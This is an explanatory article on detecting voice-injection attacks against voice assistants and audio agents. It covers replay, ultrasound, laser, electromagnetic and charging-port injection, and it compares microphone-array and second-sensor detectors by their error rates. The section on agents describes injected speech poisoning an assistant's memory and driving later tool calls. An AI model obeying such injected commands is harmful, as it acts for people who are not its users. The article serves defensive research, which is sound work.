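# Hardware-based defences against voice injection: microphone arrays, second sensors and the equipment they need

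## How false voice commands reach an assistant, and how detectors are scored

A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or Google Assistant, is software that turns spoken requests into actions. Voice injection means making a voice-controlled device accept a command that no authorised person spoke to it. The harm depends on what the assistant controls. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, 2020) showed that injected commands could unlock front doors, open garage doors and start cars, often because the system required no proof of who was speaking.

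Most published detectors that rely on physical evidence date from 2016 to 2024. Some compare the delay or loudness of a sound across several microphones. Others examine its spectrum, or check it against a second measurement from the speaker's body or a camera. All of them depend on evidence that arises between the speaker's mouth and the executed command, and much of that evidence is lost along the way.

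### From sound to command

Sugawara and colleagues split a voice-controlled system into voice capture, speech recognition and command execution. Injection happens during capture, and recognition and execution then work as designed.

Take a genuine command and a loudspeaker's copy of it. Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, describe both with one model. (Their detector, ArrayID, dates from 2022 and uses a ring of microphones to tell a mouth from a loudspeaker.) In simplified notation, let *x* be the bare command, a pattern of frequencies over time. A mouth shapes that pattern by a factor *M*, a loudspeaker by a different factor *L*, and the air on the way to the microphone by a factor *A*. The microphone then receives:

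- from a person: *y* = *A* · *M* · *x*
- from a loudspeaker: *y* = *A* · *L* · *x*

The bare command *x* is only a notational convenience, since no such signal exists before a person speaks. It separates the words, which are in *x*, from the evidence of whether a person or a machine produced them, which is in *M* and *L*. Developers train speech recognisers to recover the words in any voice and any room, which amounts to training them to disregard everything except *x*. The air factor also makes detection harder. When Meng and colleagues put the smart speaker in a different room, the spectra of both genuine and replayed commands changed drastically.

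Inside the microphone, sound pressure bends a thin diaphragm beside a fixed plate, and a small chip turns the changing gap into a voltage. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) describes the rest of the circuit, in which an amplifier enlarges the voltage, a low-pass filter removes frequencies above roughly 20 kHz (the limit of human hearing), and a converter samples what remains, typically 44,100 or 48,000 times a second. The output is a list of numbers that doesn't show what moved the voltage, so a recogniser can transcribe a signal caused by light on the diaphragm or interference in the wiring as readily as speech.

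Many devices have a microphone array, which is two or more microphones at known positions that record in sync. Each microphone's recording is a channel, and the unprocessed channels together are raw multi-channel audio. A sound from the left reaches the left-hand microphone slightly earlier and louder, so the raw channels contain information about where it came from. The device's audio front end then usually merges the channels, often by beamforming, which delays and adds them so that sound from one direction comes out stronger. This helps recognition, but the merged signal no longer shows how the channels differed.

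The front end passes its output to either a conventional speech recogniser or an audio language model, which is a large language model that takes sound as input. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of agents built on audio language models, distinguishes three ways of connecting sound to the language model. Some systems transcribe the speech and pass on only the text. Others give the model a continuous numerical representation of the sound, and others cut the sound into discrete units that the model processes much as it processes words. A transcript keeps only *x*. The other two designs keep more of the sound, including tone of voice, but seldom its spatial part.

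Dementyev, Zulfikar and colleagues (2026) note in *PhaseCoder* that current multimodal models take audio as a single stream, even though most modern devices, from home assistants to wearables, have microphone arrays. According to *MiDashengLM-Spatial* (2026), models trained on single-channel recordings typically reduce multi-channel input to one channel, for instance by averaging it. Averaging can erase the difference between a sound and an injected signal. Suppose the sound reaches each of two microphones with strength 0.6, while the injected signal reaches only one, with strength 1.2. Both average to 0.6, and no later stage can recover the difference.

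*Any Channel Count, One Token Stream* (November 2026) explains that many general-purpose models stay with one channel to keep their general performance stable and to limit interference from redundant input. This choice can be reversed, at least in research systems. Dementyev and colleagues computed a compact spatial summary from all the raw channels every quarter of a second and gave it to a language model alongside the ordinary audio. They trained the model to locate talkers, answer questions about their positions and transcribe a chosen one, which are different tasks from deciding whether a talker is a person.

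### The routes of injection and what each leaves behind

The simplest route is replay, in which an attacker plays recorded or synthetic speech through an ordinary loudspeaker. Replay exploits no flaw in the microphone. The trace it leaves is the factor *L*. A loudspeaker pushes air with a vibrating diaphragm, while a person uses vocal cords, mouth and lips, so the two produce different spectra. In an example from Meng and colleagues, the phrase "OK Google" and its replayed copy differ clearly between 20 and 300 Hz. The two sources also create different sound fields, or patterns of sound pressure in the space around the source and device. These differences are subtle, and the room's acoustics can mask them.

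Every other route is out-of-band injection, which uses something other than audible sound. *SoK*, a review of sensor weaknesses (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), sorts these routes by physics. The signal can be of the kind the sensor expects but outside its intended range, as ultrasound is for a microphone. It can also be another kind of energy, such as light or an electromagnetic wave, which part of the sensor accidentally converts into a voltage.

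Ultrasound becomes audible speech inside the microphone because the electronics are not perfectly linear. Song and Mittal write the amplifier's output for an input *S* as *G*₁*S* + *G*₂*S*² + …, where the first term is a faithful copy of the input and the later terms are distortion. Squaring the sum of two tones creates new tones, including one at the difference between their frequencies. Two ultrasonic tones 5 kHz apart therefore leave a 5 kHz tone in the recording, while the low-pass filter removes the originals. Speech can be recorded in the same way without being audible in the room.

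When a microphone converts ultrasound or laser light into a voice signal, it leaves traces that detectors can use. *MicGuard* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that some recordings of ultrasound injection contain a constant-frequency line from beginning to end, left over from the carrier, the high-frequency wave that transports the speech. Some laser recordings had the line as well. A more general sign was a disordered spectrum, which the paper attributes to circuits handling signals they were not designed for. Another detector, EarArray, uses differences in how ultrasound weakens across the microphones of an array.

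Light can inject commands because microphones respond to it as if it were sound. The most obvious sign of such an attack, as Sugawara and colleagues point out, is that a single laser excites only one of a device's microphones, while sound reaches them all. They left building and testing a check for this to future work, and warned that attackers could try to defeat it. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) reports from an initial investigation that laser-injected commands also have extra noise at low to middle frequencies and no echo or reverberation. The factor *A* in the model above is missing because the command never travelled through the room as sound.

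Electromagnetic injection also bypasses sound, but it uses wires and circuit tracks inside the device as unintended antennas. Liu and colleagues found the spectral disorder in these recordings, but no carrier line. A detector that checked only for carrier lines would therefore miss this type of attack.

Commands injected through a wire give a detector the least evidence. Modern phones carry headphone audio through the charging port, and *GhostTalk* (Wang, Guo and Yan, 2022) showed that a command can enter there as a voltage. No sound crosses the air, so the command has no arrival times, direction or sound field to measure. The injected audio also got past several existing detectors of machine-made speech. Xiao and colleagues rate redundancy, or adding sensors of the same kind, as ineffective against signals conducted along cables, because such a signal can spread to every sensor.

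### Why it matters more when assistants remember and act

A false command usually made an older assistant take one wrong action. The agents in the survey by Wang, Kang and colleagues can do more with what they hear. The Audio2Tool benchmark tests spoken requests that call software tools in cars, homes and wearable devices. CarMem, a system cited in the survey, stores a driver's preferences and retrieves them in later sessions. An injected sentence could therefore enter memory and influence an action days later, after the raw audio is gone.

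The system infers from the sound and its context who spoke and whom they addressed, and a policy then permits or refuses the requested operation. According to the survey, security fails when the policy permits an operation that it would have refused if the system had correctly identified the speaker and addressee, even if the system transcribed the words accurately.

It is less clear how far such attacks have spread beyond theory. Researchers have shown memory poisoning many times in text-based agents, but Wang and colleagues found that it has rarely been tested in audio agents. Similarly, researchers have evaluated most sensing-stage defences on speech recognition, speaker verification or speech privacy, and the survey calls their effectiveness in audio agents "less established", which is milder than "untested". The physics gives some grounds for optimism, because a laser leaves the same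 trace in a microphone whatever software processes the signal.

Less is known about what happens after detection. According to the survey, the controls that approve or block an agent's tool calls rarely take the source of the sound as an input. A detector could therefore correctly identify a false command without affecting whether the agent carries it out.

### Passive and second-signal detection

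Liveness detection determines whether speech comes from a person who is present or from a machine. Passive detection uses only the audio the device already records. Second-signal detection adds a measurement that should agree with the voice, such as skin vibration, a radar reading or video of the lips. Meng and colleagues call this second approach multi-factor authentication and list versions based on acceleration, electromagnetic fields, ultrasound, Wi-Fi and millimetre-wave radar. They object that these versions either require the user to carry a sensor or send probe signals through the room.

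Passive detection spares the user that trouble, but it works only if the injection leaves a trace in the audio. A second signal tests whether a person was speaking when the command arrived. In principle, the result is the same whether the false command came from a loudspeaker or a cable.

### The error rates

A detector can fail in two ways. The false acceptance rate is the share of injected commands that it lets through. If it lets through 30 of 1,000 injected commands, the rate is 3%. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine commands that it blocks. If it blocks 15 of the owner's 500 commands, that rate is also 3%.

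Most detectors give each command a score and block those on the wrong side of a threshold. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, as in this invented example:

| Threshold | Injected commands accepted, of 1,000 | False acceptance rate | Genuine commands blocked, of 500 | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 8% | 5 | 1% |
| Middle | 30 | 3% | 15 | 3% |
| Strict | 10 | 1% | 40 | 8% |

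The equal error rate is the value of both error rates at the threshold where they match, here 3%. It lets readers compare detectors whose designers chose different thresholds. Tossing a coin would give an equal error rate of 50%, because it would accept half the injected commands and block half the genuine ones. Some papers, including *MicGuard*, instead report the area under the curve, which is the probability that the detector rates a random injected command as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Chance is also 50% on this measure, but higher values are better.

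Meng and colleagues report that, in their main test, ArrayID wrongly accepted 13 of 22,539 injected commands, about 0.06%, and wrongly rejected 40 of 10,241 genuine ones, or 0.39%. The equal error rate was 0.17% and overall accuracy was 99.84%. Accuracy alone can mislead on data like these, because more than two thirds of the samples were injected, so a device that blocked every command would have scored 69%. The researchers also trained the detector on half of a pool of recordings from 20 people and tested it on the other half, which is an easier test than new speakers in an unfamiliar room.

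In a home, nearly all commands are genuine, so false rejections decide whether people keep the detector switched on. If a household speaks 20 commands a day, a detector with a false rejection rate of 0.39% would wrongly reject one about every 13 days, while one with a rate of 3% would reject about four a week.

### Three degrees of dependence on equipment

Low error rates are of little use if the device cannot supply what the detector needs. Dedicated equipment here means a sensor, a microphone layout or access to data that an ordinary consumer device does not provide. Detectors depend on it to three degrees:

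- **The sensor is missing.** A check against skin vibration needs something touching the skin, and a smart speaker on a shelf has nothing of the kind. Someone must buy, wear or install the part.
- **The sensor is there, but its data are closed to the software.** Smart speakers contain arrays, yet Meng and colleagues note that users get only the transcribed text, so they recorded on development boards instead.
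- **The data are available.** A detector that needs one ordinary audio channel can run wherever an app may record sound.

The middle case depends on who wants to run the detector. A manufacturer can read its own microphones, and Meng and colleagues expect that a company such as Amazon could run their detector in its cloud alongside speech recognition. An outside developer with the same code and the same speaker could not run it, because they could not read the speaker's microphones.

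A passive defence may still need extra hardware, depending on the device. ArrayID is passive, and its designers say it needs no extra device because mainstream smart speakers already have the microphones. Liu and colleagues count microphone arrays among the extra hardware that burdens users and that simpler devices lack. Both descriptions are fair for the devices each group had in mind. ArrayID's designers were considering a six-microphone smart speaker, while Liu and colleagues were considering a range of devices that included bare microphone sensors.

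## Arrival times and direction

Sound takes about 0.03 milliseconds to travel one centimetre. The time difference of arrival is the delay between a word reaching one microphone and reaching another. It depends on the position of the source, and neither the words spoken nor the quality of an imitation of the owner's voice changes it.

### Measuring the delay

A device doesn't know in advance when a word began, so it slides one channel's recording past the other's and looks for the best match. This is cross-correlation. For channels *x*₁ and *x*₂ and a shift of *k* samples, it computes

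*R*(*k*) = Σₙ *x*₁(*n*) · *x*₂(*n* + *k*)

Suppose the first channel reads 0, 2, 5, −3, 0, 0, 0 and the second reads 0, 0, 0, 2, 5, −3, 0. At a shift of two samples the pulses line up, and the products of the paired samples sum to 4 + 25 + 9 = 38. At a shift of one or three, they sum to −5. The delay is therefore two samples, and dividing by the sampling rate converts it to seconds.

In real speech, a vowel's waveform repeats many times, so a wrong shift can match almost as well as the right one. According to Lee, Zhao and colleagues in *Using Sonar for Liveness Detection to Protect Smart Speakers against Remote Attackers* (2020), the most popular remedy is a variant called GCC-PHAT. It gives every frequency equal weight before comparing the channels, so a few loud frequencies cannot dominate. SRP-PHAT extends this to a whole array by adding up the evidence from every pair of microphones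 for each possible direction. It works better in difficult rooms but needs much more computation.

### From delay to angle

When the source is far away compared with the spacing of the microphones, the sound arrives as a nearly flat wave. If it arrives at an angle θ to the line joining two microphones a distance *d* apart, it travels an extra *d* · cos θ to reach the second one. Dividing that by the speed of sound *v* gives the delay τ. Blue, Abdullah and colleagues (2018), in *2MA*, use the same relation turned round:

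θ = arccos(*v*τ / *d*)

A sound from straight ahead (90°) reaches both microphones at the same time. The delay is longest when the sound travels along the line between them, and it then equals the distance between the microphones divided by the speed of sound (*d* / *v*). For microphones 10 cm apart, that is 0.29 milliseconds. Few smart speakers have room for much wider spacing. Meng and colleagues, for example, model the third-generation Amazon Echo as a ring with a radius of 5 cm.

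The recording divides this short delay into samples, and the sampling rate decides how many there are:

| Sampling rate | Distance sound travels in one sample | Longest delay over 10 cm | Change of angle for one sample, near straight ahead | Change of angle for the last whole sample, near the line of the microphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 kHz | 7 mm | 14 samples | 4° | 22° |
| 16 kHz | 21 mm | 4.7 samples | 12° | over 30° |

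For a person standing 2 metres in front of the microphones, a sideways step of about 14 cm changes the difference in arrival times by one sample at 48 kHz. At 16 kHz, the same change takes a step of about 44 cm. A single pair of microphones is close to useless at 16 kHz when the person is off to the side. Software can detect smaller movements by interpolating between values of *R*(*k*) to estimate fractions of a sample, but noise and echoes limit how much this helps.

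A single pair of microphones also cannot distinguish front from back, because both give the same delay. Adding a third microphone off the line solves this. Distance is a bigger problem, because a flat wave produces almost the same delays from 2 metres away as from 4. Lee and colleagues, whose microphones were 3.3 to 7.5 cm apart, gave up on locating people and measured only their direction.

### Delay-and-sum beamforming

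Beamforming runs the same geometry in the other direction. It starts from a chosen angle, works out the delay that each microphone should show, removes those delays and averages the channels:

*y*(*t*, θ) = (1/*N*) · Σᵢ *x*ᵢ(*t* + τᵢ(θ))

Here *N* is the number of microphones and τᵢ(θ) is the delay at microphone *i* for sound from angle θ, measured from a common reference point. Sound from the chosen angle lines up, while sound from other angles does not, so it partly cancels.

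How much of a sound from the side cancels depends on its wavelength. Suppose two microphones are 10 cm apart, the beam is aimed straight ahead, and a tone arrives from the side along the line of the microphones. At 1,715 Hz, the microphones are half a wavelength apart, so a crest at one coincides with a trough at the other and the tone cancels completely. At 300 Hz, they are less than a tenth of a wavelength apart, and the tone keeps 96% of its amplitude. A device this size is therefore barely directional at the lowest voice frequencies.

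To find a source, software aims the beam in many directions and compares the power received from each. Neri and Virtanen (2026), in *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps*, do this for 3,731 combinations of horizontal and vertical angle, then train a small neural network on the resulting maps to distinguish people from loudspeakers.

### Speech sounds inside the mouth

People form a "p" at the lips, a "t" behind the teeth and a "k" at the back of the mouth, so at very short range the apparent source of the sound moves slightly during a phrase. VoiceLive (2016), a liveness detector for phones, checks for that movement. A replayed phrase lacks it because a loudspeaker's diaphragm stays in one place.

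The phone first uses its gyroscope, loudspeaker and microphone to measure its distance and angle from the user. It then records the phrase in stereo and tracks how the delay between its two microphones changes from one speech sound to the next. The first measurement is needed because this pattern of delays depends on the phone's position.

VoiceLive's designers tested it with only 12 participants, using several types of phone. It was over 99% accurate on fixed passphrases, with an equal error rate of around 1%, and around 99% accurate on free speech, with an equal error rate of about 2%.

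The designers say users could hold the phone at different distances and angles, but the phone has to be close to the mouth. Suppose its microphones are 15 cm apart and centred 10 cm from the mouth. If the sound source moves 2 cm parallel to the line of the microphones, the difference between the two path lengths changes by 2.4 cm, or about three samples at 48 kHz. From a metre away, the same movement changes it by 3 mm, less than half a sample. The phone also has to stay still relative to the mouth, because if the user's hand drifts 2 cm during the phrase, the delay changes as much as it does with the speech sounds. The method therefore does not transfer to a smart speaker across the room.

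### Checking that a person is where the voice is

Even from across a room, the delays between microphones can support a cruder check of whether the voice comes from the direction of a person. A hacked television or baby monitor playing a command to an empty room would fail this check.

EchoSafe (2017), by Tian, Yang, Srivastava and colleagues, used sonar for this purpose. Lee and colleagues say it needed retraining whenever someone moved the furniture. Their own 2020 system, Speaker-Sonar, needs no training. To imitate an Amazon Echo, they built it from a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer), a circular board of eight microphones and an ordinary music loudspeaker.

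The loudspeaker plays seven tones between 18 and 20.4 kHz, which most adults cannot hear. Walls and furniture reflect them unchanged, while a moving body shifts their frequency. This is the Doppler effect, and for a person approaching at speed *u* the shift of a tone of frequency *f* is

Δ*f* = 2*u* · *f* / (*v* − *u*)

Someone walking at 1 metre a second shifts a 19 kHz tone by about 111 Hz. Speaker-Sonar can distinguish frequencies about 12 Hz apart, but it ignores shifts smaller than four times that to avoid mistaking the tone itself for movement. The slowest movement it detects consistently is therefore about 0.4 metres a second.

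The system then removes the unshifted tones and applies a version of SRP-PHAT to what remains to find the direction of the moving person. It applies the same method to the lower frequencies to find the direction of the voice, and accepts the command if the two directions agree. The person's direction has to be a range, since arms and shoulders move separately and can span 20 to 30 degrees at one metre.

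People often stand still when they talk to a speaker, so the system stores the last direction in which it detected movement. It deletes that direction when the person walks away, or after five minutes without even a small movement. After that, someone sitting still has to wave before giving a command.

Lee and colleagues tested the system in a living room, generally with 100 trials for each condition and the hacked loudspeaker 135° away from the user. Averaged over three ways of approaching the device, the error rates were:

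| Distance of the user | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 2% | 7% |
| 1 m | 4% | 6% |
| 1.5 m | 5% | 6% |
| 2 m | 7% | 10% |
| 2.5 m | 67% | 69% |
| 3 m | 78% | 85% |

The paper reports that, within 2 metres, the system rejected 95.5% of injected commands but also blocked about 7% of genuine ones. Owners in the researchers' survey gave six or seven commands a day, so the system would block roughly one genuine command per household every two days.

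Beyond 2 metres the system does worse than chance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to weak reflections, which explains why it blocked genuine commands. Weak reflections explain less well why so many injected commands got through, since the design rejects everything when it detects nobody in range. In a separate test with no user in range, it did reject all 50 injected commands.

A trial with 11 volunteers gave results close to those within 2 metres. The angle between the user and the hacked loudspeaker affected the results more than the individual user did. The system rejected over 90% of injected commands when the angle was at least 20°, and about 80% when it was 10°.

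The 2-metre limit would affect many homes. In the survey of 411 owners, a little over 60% said they spoke to their device from within that distance. About three quarters were willing to come closer, and more than 80% would do so for sensitive commands. Lee and colleagues suggest applying the check only to those commands. The system also needs a clear line between the device and the person, so it would reject someone calling from behind a doorway.

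The tones play continuously, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge could disturb pets and worry people concerned about their health. In *EarArray* (2021), Zhang, Ji and colleagues raise the same objection to another defence, which constantly emits ultrasound to cancel injected commands.

### Checking against a second device

Blue and colleagues' system, 2MA ("two microphone authentication"), locates the user without sonar by assuming that they have their phone on them. The phone marks the user's position and makes a second recording of what was said. Apart from the phone, the system needs only the microphones and network connection that a smart speaker already has.

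The phone and the smart speaker first establish a shared secret key. When someone speaks a command, both devices record it and reduce it to a digest, a string of 512 bits for every second of audio. Noise or a different microphone changes this digest only slightly, so two recordings of the same sentence give similar strings, whereas an ordinary cryptographic digest changes completely if a single bit of the input changes.

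The phone then plays a chirp at around 20 kHz carrying a short code that only a holder of the key could compute, and sends its digest over the network. The smart speaker checks that the voice came from roughly the same direction as the chirp and that the two digests are similar. If the phone is out of the room, there is no chirp and the command fails. Unlike sonar, this method makes a sound only when someone speaks.

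Blue and colleagues tested the direction check on a square of four microphones, 5.9 cm on each side, recording at 44,100 samples a second. The longest possible delay, across the diagonal, was 11 samples, and they discarded recordings with longer delays, which they attributed to computer faults. They took the arrival time on each channel as the moment the sound first crossed a threshold, which is simpler than cross-correlation. When a voice and a chirp came from the same place, their measured angles differed by 4.6° on average.

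How much difference to tolerate is a choice of threshold:

| Allowed difference in angle | Genuine commands blocked, of 80 | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate, injection from outside the allowed angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5° | 32 | 40% | about 4% |
| ±10° | 7 | 9% | 6% |
| ±15° | 0 | 0% | 4.5% |

The researchers chose a limit of ±15°. No failures in 80 trials is encouraging, though a true failure rate of nearly 4% could produce the same result by chance. The last column needs more careful reading because it excludes any source within the allowed angle. This 30° wedge is a twelfth of a full circle, and 3 metres from the device it is 1.6 metres wide, enough to hold a person and a television. The test was also easier than real use, because the chirps came from a loudspeaker and the researchers paired voices and chirps recorded separately.

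The system also tries to catch commands that people cannot hear or understand. The smart speaker transcribes what it heard, has a synthetic voice read the transcript, and compares the digest of that reading with the original. None of the ten distorted and four ultrasonic samples from earlier attacks passed. However, in an office with background noise, only 62 of 80 genuine commands passed, a false rejection rate of 22.5%. The paper's claim of "zero false positives" covers the direction check alone. Many of the failures came from the first second of the recording, which Blue and colleagues attribute to late detection of the activation phrase.

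### Echoes, weak channels and the wrong source

An echo reaches the microphones from the direction of the wall that reflected it, with arrival times that match that direction, so it looks like another source to the software. A small room produces many such echoes. Lee and colleagues assume that owners will keep the device at least 30 cm from any wall. When they moved it to within 10 cm, accuracy fell less than they had expected, and mainly for users less than a metre away with the hacked loudspeaker only 10° to 20° to one side.

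In 2026, Neri and Virtanen reported that maps made with SRP-PHAT led to more errors than maps made with plain delay-and-sum beamforming on three of four arrays. They suggest that reverberation and noise caused the difference. The gap was clearly larger than the uncertainty only on the two-microphone array, so this is weak evidence that more elaborate processing can increase errors.

Delays are also less useful when the injection is not ordinary sound. Ultrasound bends poorly around obstacles, so the body of a smart speaker shields the microphones on the far side. Zhang and colleagues argue that some channels then contain too little signal to time, which makes delay-based location much worse. They instead locate an attacker by which microphone received the most power, but this gives only one of four broad directions. A laser aimed at one microphone produces no matching signal in the other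 channels, so there are no delays to measure.

Even a perfect measurement of direction cannot distinguish a person from a loudspeaker in the same direction. Both Speaker-Sonar and 2MA would accept a command from a television directly behind the person speaking to the device. Both groups of researchers acknowledge this and rely on the owner, who would presumably hear the command and cancel it. Blue and colleagues note that this fails if the owner has difficulty hearing, and suggest that the phone could display each command for confirmation.

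## Loudness differences across microphones, used against ultrasound and light

The weak or missing channels that make ultrasound and laser light hard to time can also help reveal an attack. Speech in a room reaches every microphone on a small device at nearly the same loudness, so a command that is strong in one channel and faint in another probably didn't travel as ordinary sound. EarArray, the 2021 detector by Zhang and colleagues, applies this idea to ultrasound. Researchers have published more proposals than tests of it for light.

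### Why ultrasound arrives unevenly

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why a sound may be weaker at one microphone than at another: the distance from the source, absorption by the air, and the shadow of the device itself. Their introduction stresses absorption, which they describe as growing with the square of the frequency. By that rule, air absorbs a 25 kHz tone 2,500 times as strongly as a 500 Hz tone. In their model, a sound of strength *E* that travels an extra distance Δ*d* fades to

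*E*(*d* + Δ*d*) = *E*(*d*) · e^(−*a*Δ*d*)

where *a* depends on the frequency. The ratio of 2,500 sounds decisive, but the microphones on a smart speaker are only about 10 cm apart, and air absorbs very little of any sound over 10 cm.

Air absorbs little ultrasound over 10 cm. *Weather conditions determine attenuation and speed of sound* (Goerlitz, 2018), a paper from bat research, calculates the losses with formulae from ISO's *Acoustics* (1993), the international standard for sound absorption outdoors. Losses are given in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which a drop of 3 dB halves the power and a drop of 10 dB leaves a tenth. Air absorbs about 0.5 dB per metre at 20 kHz, or at most 0.9 dB in unfavourable weather, and about 3 dB per metre at 80 kHz. Over 10 cm, the loss is therefore 0.05 to 0.3 dB, or roughly 1% to 7% of the power. EarArray's tests used ultrasound between these two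 frequencies, at 25 to 40 kHz.

The square rule is also incomplete. It covers losses from the air's viscosity, heat conduction and rotating molecules, but vibrating oxygen molecules generally absorb much more sound, according to the supporting material for *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Ultrasonic Acoustic Deterrent for Reducing Bat Fatalities*, a study of wind turbines. Goerlitz's figures include this larger loss and are still tiny over 10 cm.

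Distance matters more, but only when the source is close. As sound spreads out, its power falls with the square of the distance from the source, which weakens speech and ultrasound equally. If a source is 30 cm from the centre of a device 10 cm wide, the nearest microphone is 25 cm away and the farthest 35 cm, so the sound levels they receive differ by 2.9 dB. The difference is 0.9 dB at 1 metre and 0.3 dB at 3 metres.

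The remaining explanation is the acoustic shadow cast by the device. A wave bends easily round an object much smaller than its wavelength. A 500 Hz wave is 69 cm long, about seven times the width of a 10 cm cylinder, so it reaches the far side almost undiminished. A 25 kHz wave is 1.4 cm long, about a seventh of the cylinder's width, so the cylinder casts a shadow. Zhang and colleagues simulated both waves meeting a cylinder of this width, with the source 30 to 180 cm away. The 500 Hz sound was close to uniform around the cylinder. At 25 kHz almost no energy reached the back, even with the source 180 cm away. In a short summary of the project, Zhang and Ji attribute the loudness differences mainly to obstruction by the device's surface, which the comparison of wavelengths supports.

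The microphone then enlarges the difference. In Song and Mittal's formula, the audible voice comes from the squared term, so halving the strength of the ultrasound reduces the recovered voice to a quarter. A 10 dB difference in the air becomes 20 dB in the recording. EarArray's published model leaves this step out, although real recordings would contain its effect.

To check the simulation, the researchers played a 500 Hz tone from a small Bluetooth loudspeaker and then sent the same tone on a 25 kHz ultrasonic carrier. They repeated this every 30 degrees around a cylinder with five microphones and calculated the variance of the power across the channels. With the source at 30 cm, the variance was 0.17 to 0.5 for the ordinary tone and 0.65 to 1 for the ultrasonic one. Farther away, the ranges were 0.15 to 0.62 and 0.57 to 1, which overlap slightly. A single threshold on variance would therefore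 have misclassified some cases, and the finished detector uses three measurements.

### From five channels to a decision

With the ultrasound itself filtered out, EarArray works on the speech that remains and infers how it travelled from how unevenly it arrived. It does so in five steps:

1. A band-pass filter keeps frequencies from 50 Hz to 2 kHz, which Zhang and colleagues take as the typical range of a voice.
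2. The software cuts the recording into pieces of 0.4 seconds, each overlapping the next by half, and discards the pieces without speech.
3. It measures the power of each remaining piece in every channel.
4. It calculates three features that describe how much the channels differ.
5. A classifier uses the features to label the command as audible speech or ultrasound injection.

The filter also helps in a way the paper doesn't mention, by removing higher speech frequencies that would make a genuine command's loudness less even across the microphones. A 2 kHz wave is 17 cm long, still longer than the device is wide, but higher frequencies have shorter waves, and the device would start to cast a shadow in those too.

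The software finds the pieces with speech by taking the channel with the most power and setting a threshold of 0.04 times the power of its loudest piece plus 3 times that of its quietest. If the loudest piece has a power of 100 and the quietest 1, the threshold is 4 + 3 = 7. The rule works only if the recording has a quiet moment. If the quietest piece has more than about a third of the power of the loudest, the threshold is higher than the power of every piece and nothing counts as speech.

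Two of the features are simple statistics on the power in each channel: the range, which is the highest value minus the lowest, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average. In this invented example, the loudest channel has a power of 1:

| | Power in the five channels | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 1.00, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
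| Speech recovered from ultrasound | 1.00, 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The third feature is the Pearson correlation between the spectra of the two channels that differ most in energy. If *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the strengths of frequency *k* in the two channels, and *ā* and *b̄* are their averages, it is

*r* = Σₖ (*a*ₖ − *ā*)(*b*ₖ − *b̄*) / √[Σₖ (*a*ₖ − *ā*)² · Σₖ (*b*ₖ − *b̄*)²]

The similarity between the two channels' spectra equals 1 when they have the same shape, even if one channel is much fainter. It falls when the faint channel contains mostly background noise. Zhang and colleagues compare spectra because the delay between two microphones would lower the correlation of the waveforms even for a genuine command.

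The classifier is a support vector machine, a standard method that separates two groups of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest possible margin on either side. The researchers chose it because it is simple and needs little computation. They trained it on audible commands and on ultrasonic ones with several carrier frequencies, recorded at different positions.

### EarArray's test results

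Zhang and colleagues did not have permission to record the separate channels of commercial devices, so they built two prototypes. One was a cylinder 15 cm high and 10 cm wide, with one microphone in the middle of the top and four around the side, just below the top edge. The other was the size of a phone and had three microphones, one each on the top, back and bottom. The smart speakers listed in the paper have all their microphones on the top surface, so the cylinder was better able than they are to detect an acoustic shadow.

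The researchers used four models of phone to record 25 volunteers, 20 men and 5 women in their twenties, each speaking five commands such as "Turn on airplane mode". This gave 500 recordings. In the test of different commands, the researchers played these through a portable loudspeaker as genuine commands and sent them by ultrasound as injected ones. They worked in a single office.

| Test | Result |
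|---|---|
| Cylinder, headline result | about 99% accuracy |
| Five commands, sent from 60 cm | 98.4% to 100% correct, for injected and genuine commands alike |
| Carriers of 25, 32 and 40 kHz | best at 40 kHz, with 99.14% accuracy |
| Distances from 0.3 to 3 m | no clear change |
| Cylinder in a corner, up to 60 cm from both walls | 97.8% to 100% accuracy |
| Injected commands of varying loudness | 96.5% to 100% accuracy |
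| Phone-shaped prototype, source at 90 cm | above 96.8% accuracy |

If the lowest figure for the five commands applied to genuine speech, a household that speaks 20 commands a day would lose about one every three days.

The better result at 40 kHz fits the shadow explanation, because shorter waves bend less. The phone-shaped prototype's results also fit, because its accuracy dropped most when the sound came from between 120 and 150 degrees, where the researchers think loudness differed least across its three microphones.

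EarArray's distance test stopped at 3 metres because the injected signal was by then too weak to control a device. Sugawara and colleagues cite an earlier, stronger ultrasound system with a range of 7.6 metres, a distance that EarArray's tests don't cover.

The researchers tested the detector with background noise from a street, a restaurant, an office, a car and a shopping mall, played at up to 85 dB. As the noise increased, the detector missed slightly more injected commands but still accepted the genuine ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that high-frequency noise made the sound field uneven, but that would more naturally cause false alarms. Noise filling in the quiet channels would better explain the missed commands.

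The effect of piece length is harder to interpret. Over all positions, the area under the curve was 0.99 with 0.4-second pieces but 0.96 with 0.6-second pieces. Yet in a separate test that varied piece length, accuracy stayed above 99% for all pieces longer than 0.4 seconds. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results or state whether the training data included the test speakers and positions.

For EarArray's estimate of direction, which depends on the strongest channel, the paper's headline accuracy is 97.89%. That is the lowest of four results. The other three quarters of the circle each scored 100%, so the average was 99.5%. Zhang and colleagues blame the lower score on one microphone that was less sensitive than the rest, and they also blame it for extra false alarms from two directions. They had expected the method to be independent of the microphones' hardware, because the evidence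 arises in the air. Their own results suggest that it needs well-matched microphones.

When the researchers tried to evade their own detector, its accuracy fell to 91.1% in the worst case, and it caught 85.7% of the injected commands.

The most important limit is that the genuine commands also came out of a loudspeaker, so the classifier learned to accept loudspeakers. A replayed command passes because it is audible sound and bends round the device like any other. The paper describes EarArray as deciding whether a command is ultrasound injection or comes from a human user, but the experiment only separated ultrasound from audible sound. It also didn't measure the false rejection rate for people speaking live. That rate may well be similar to the one for loudspeaker commands, because long waves bend round a device whatever produces them.

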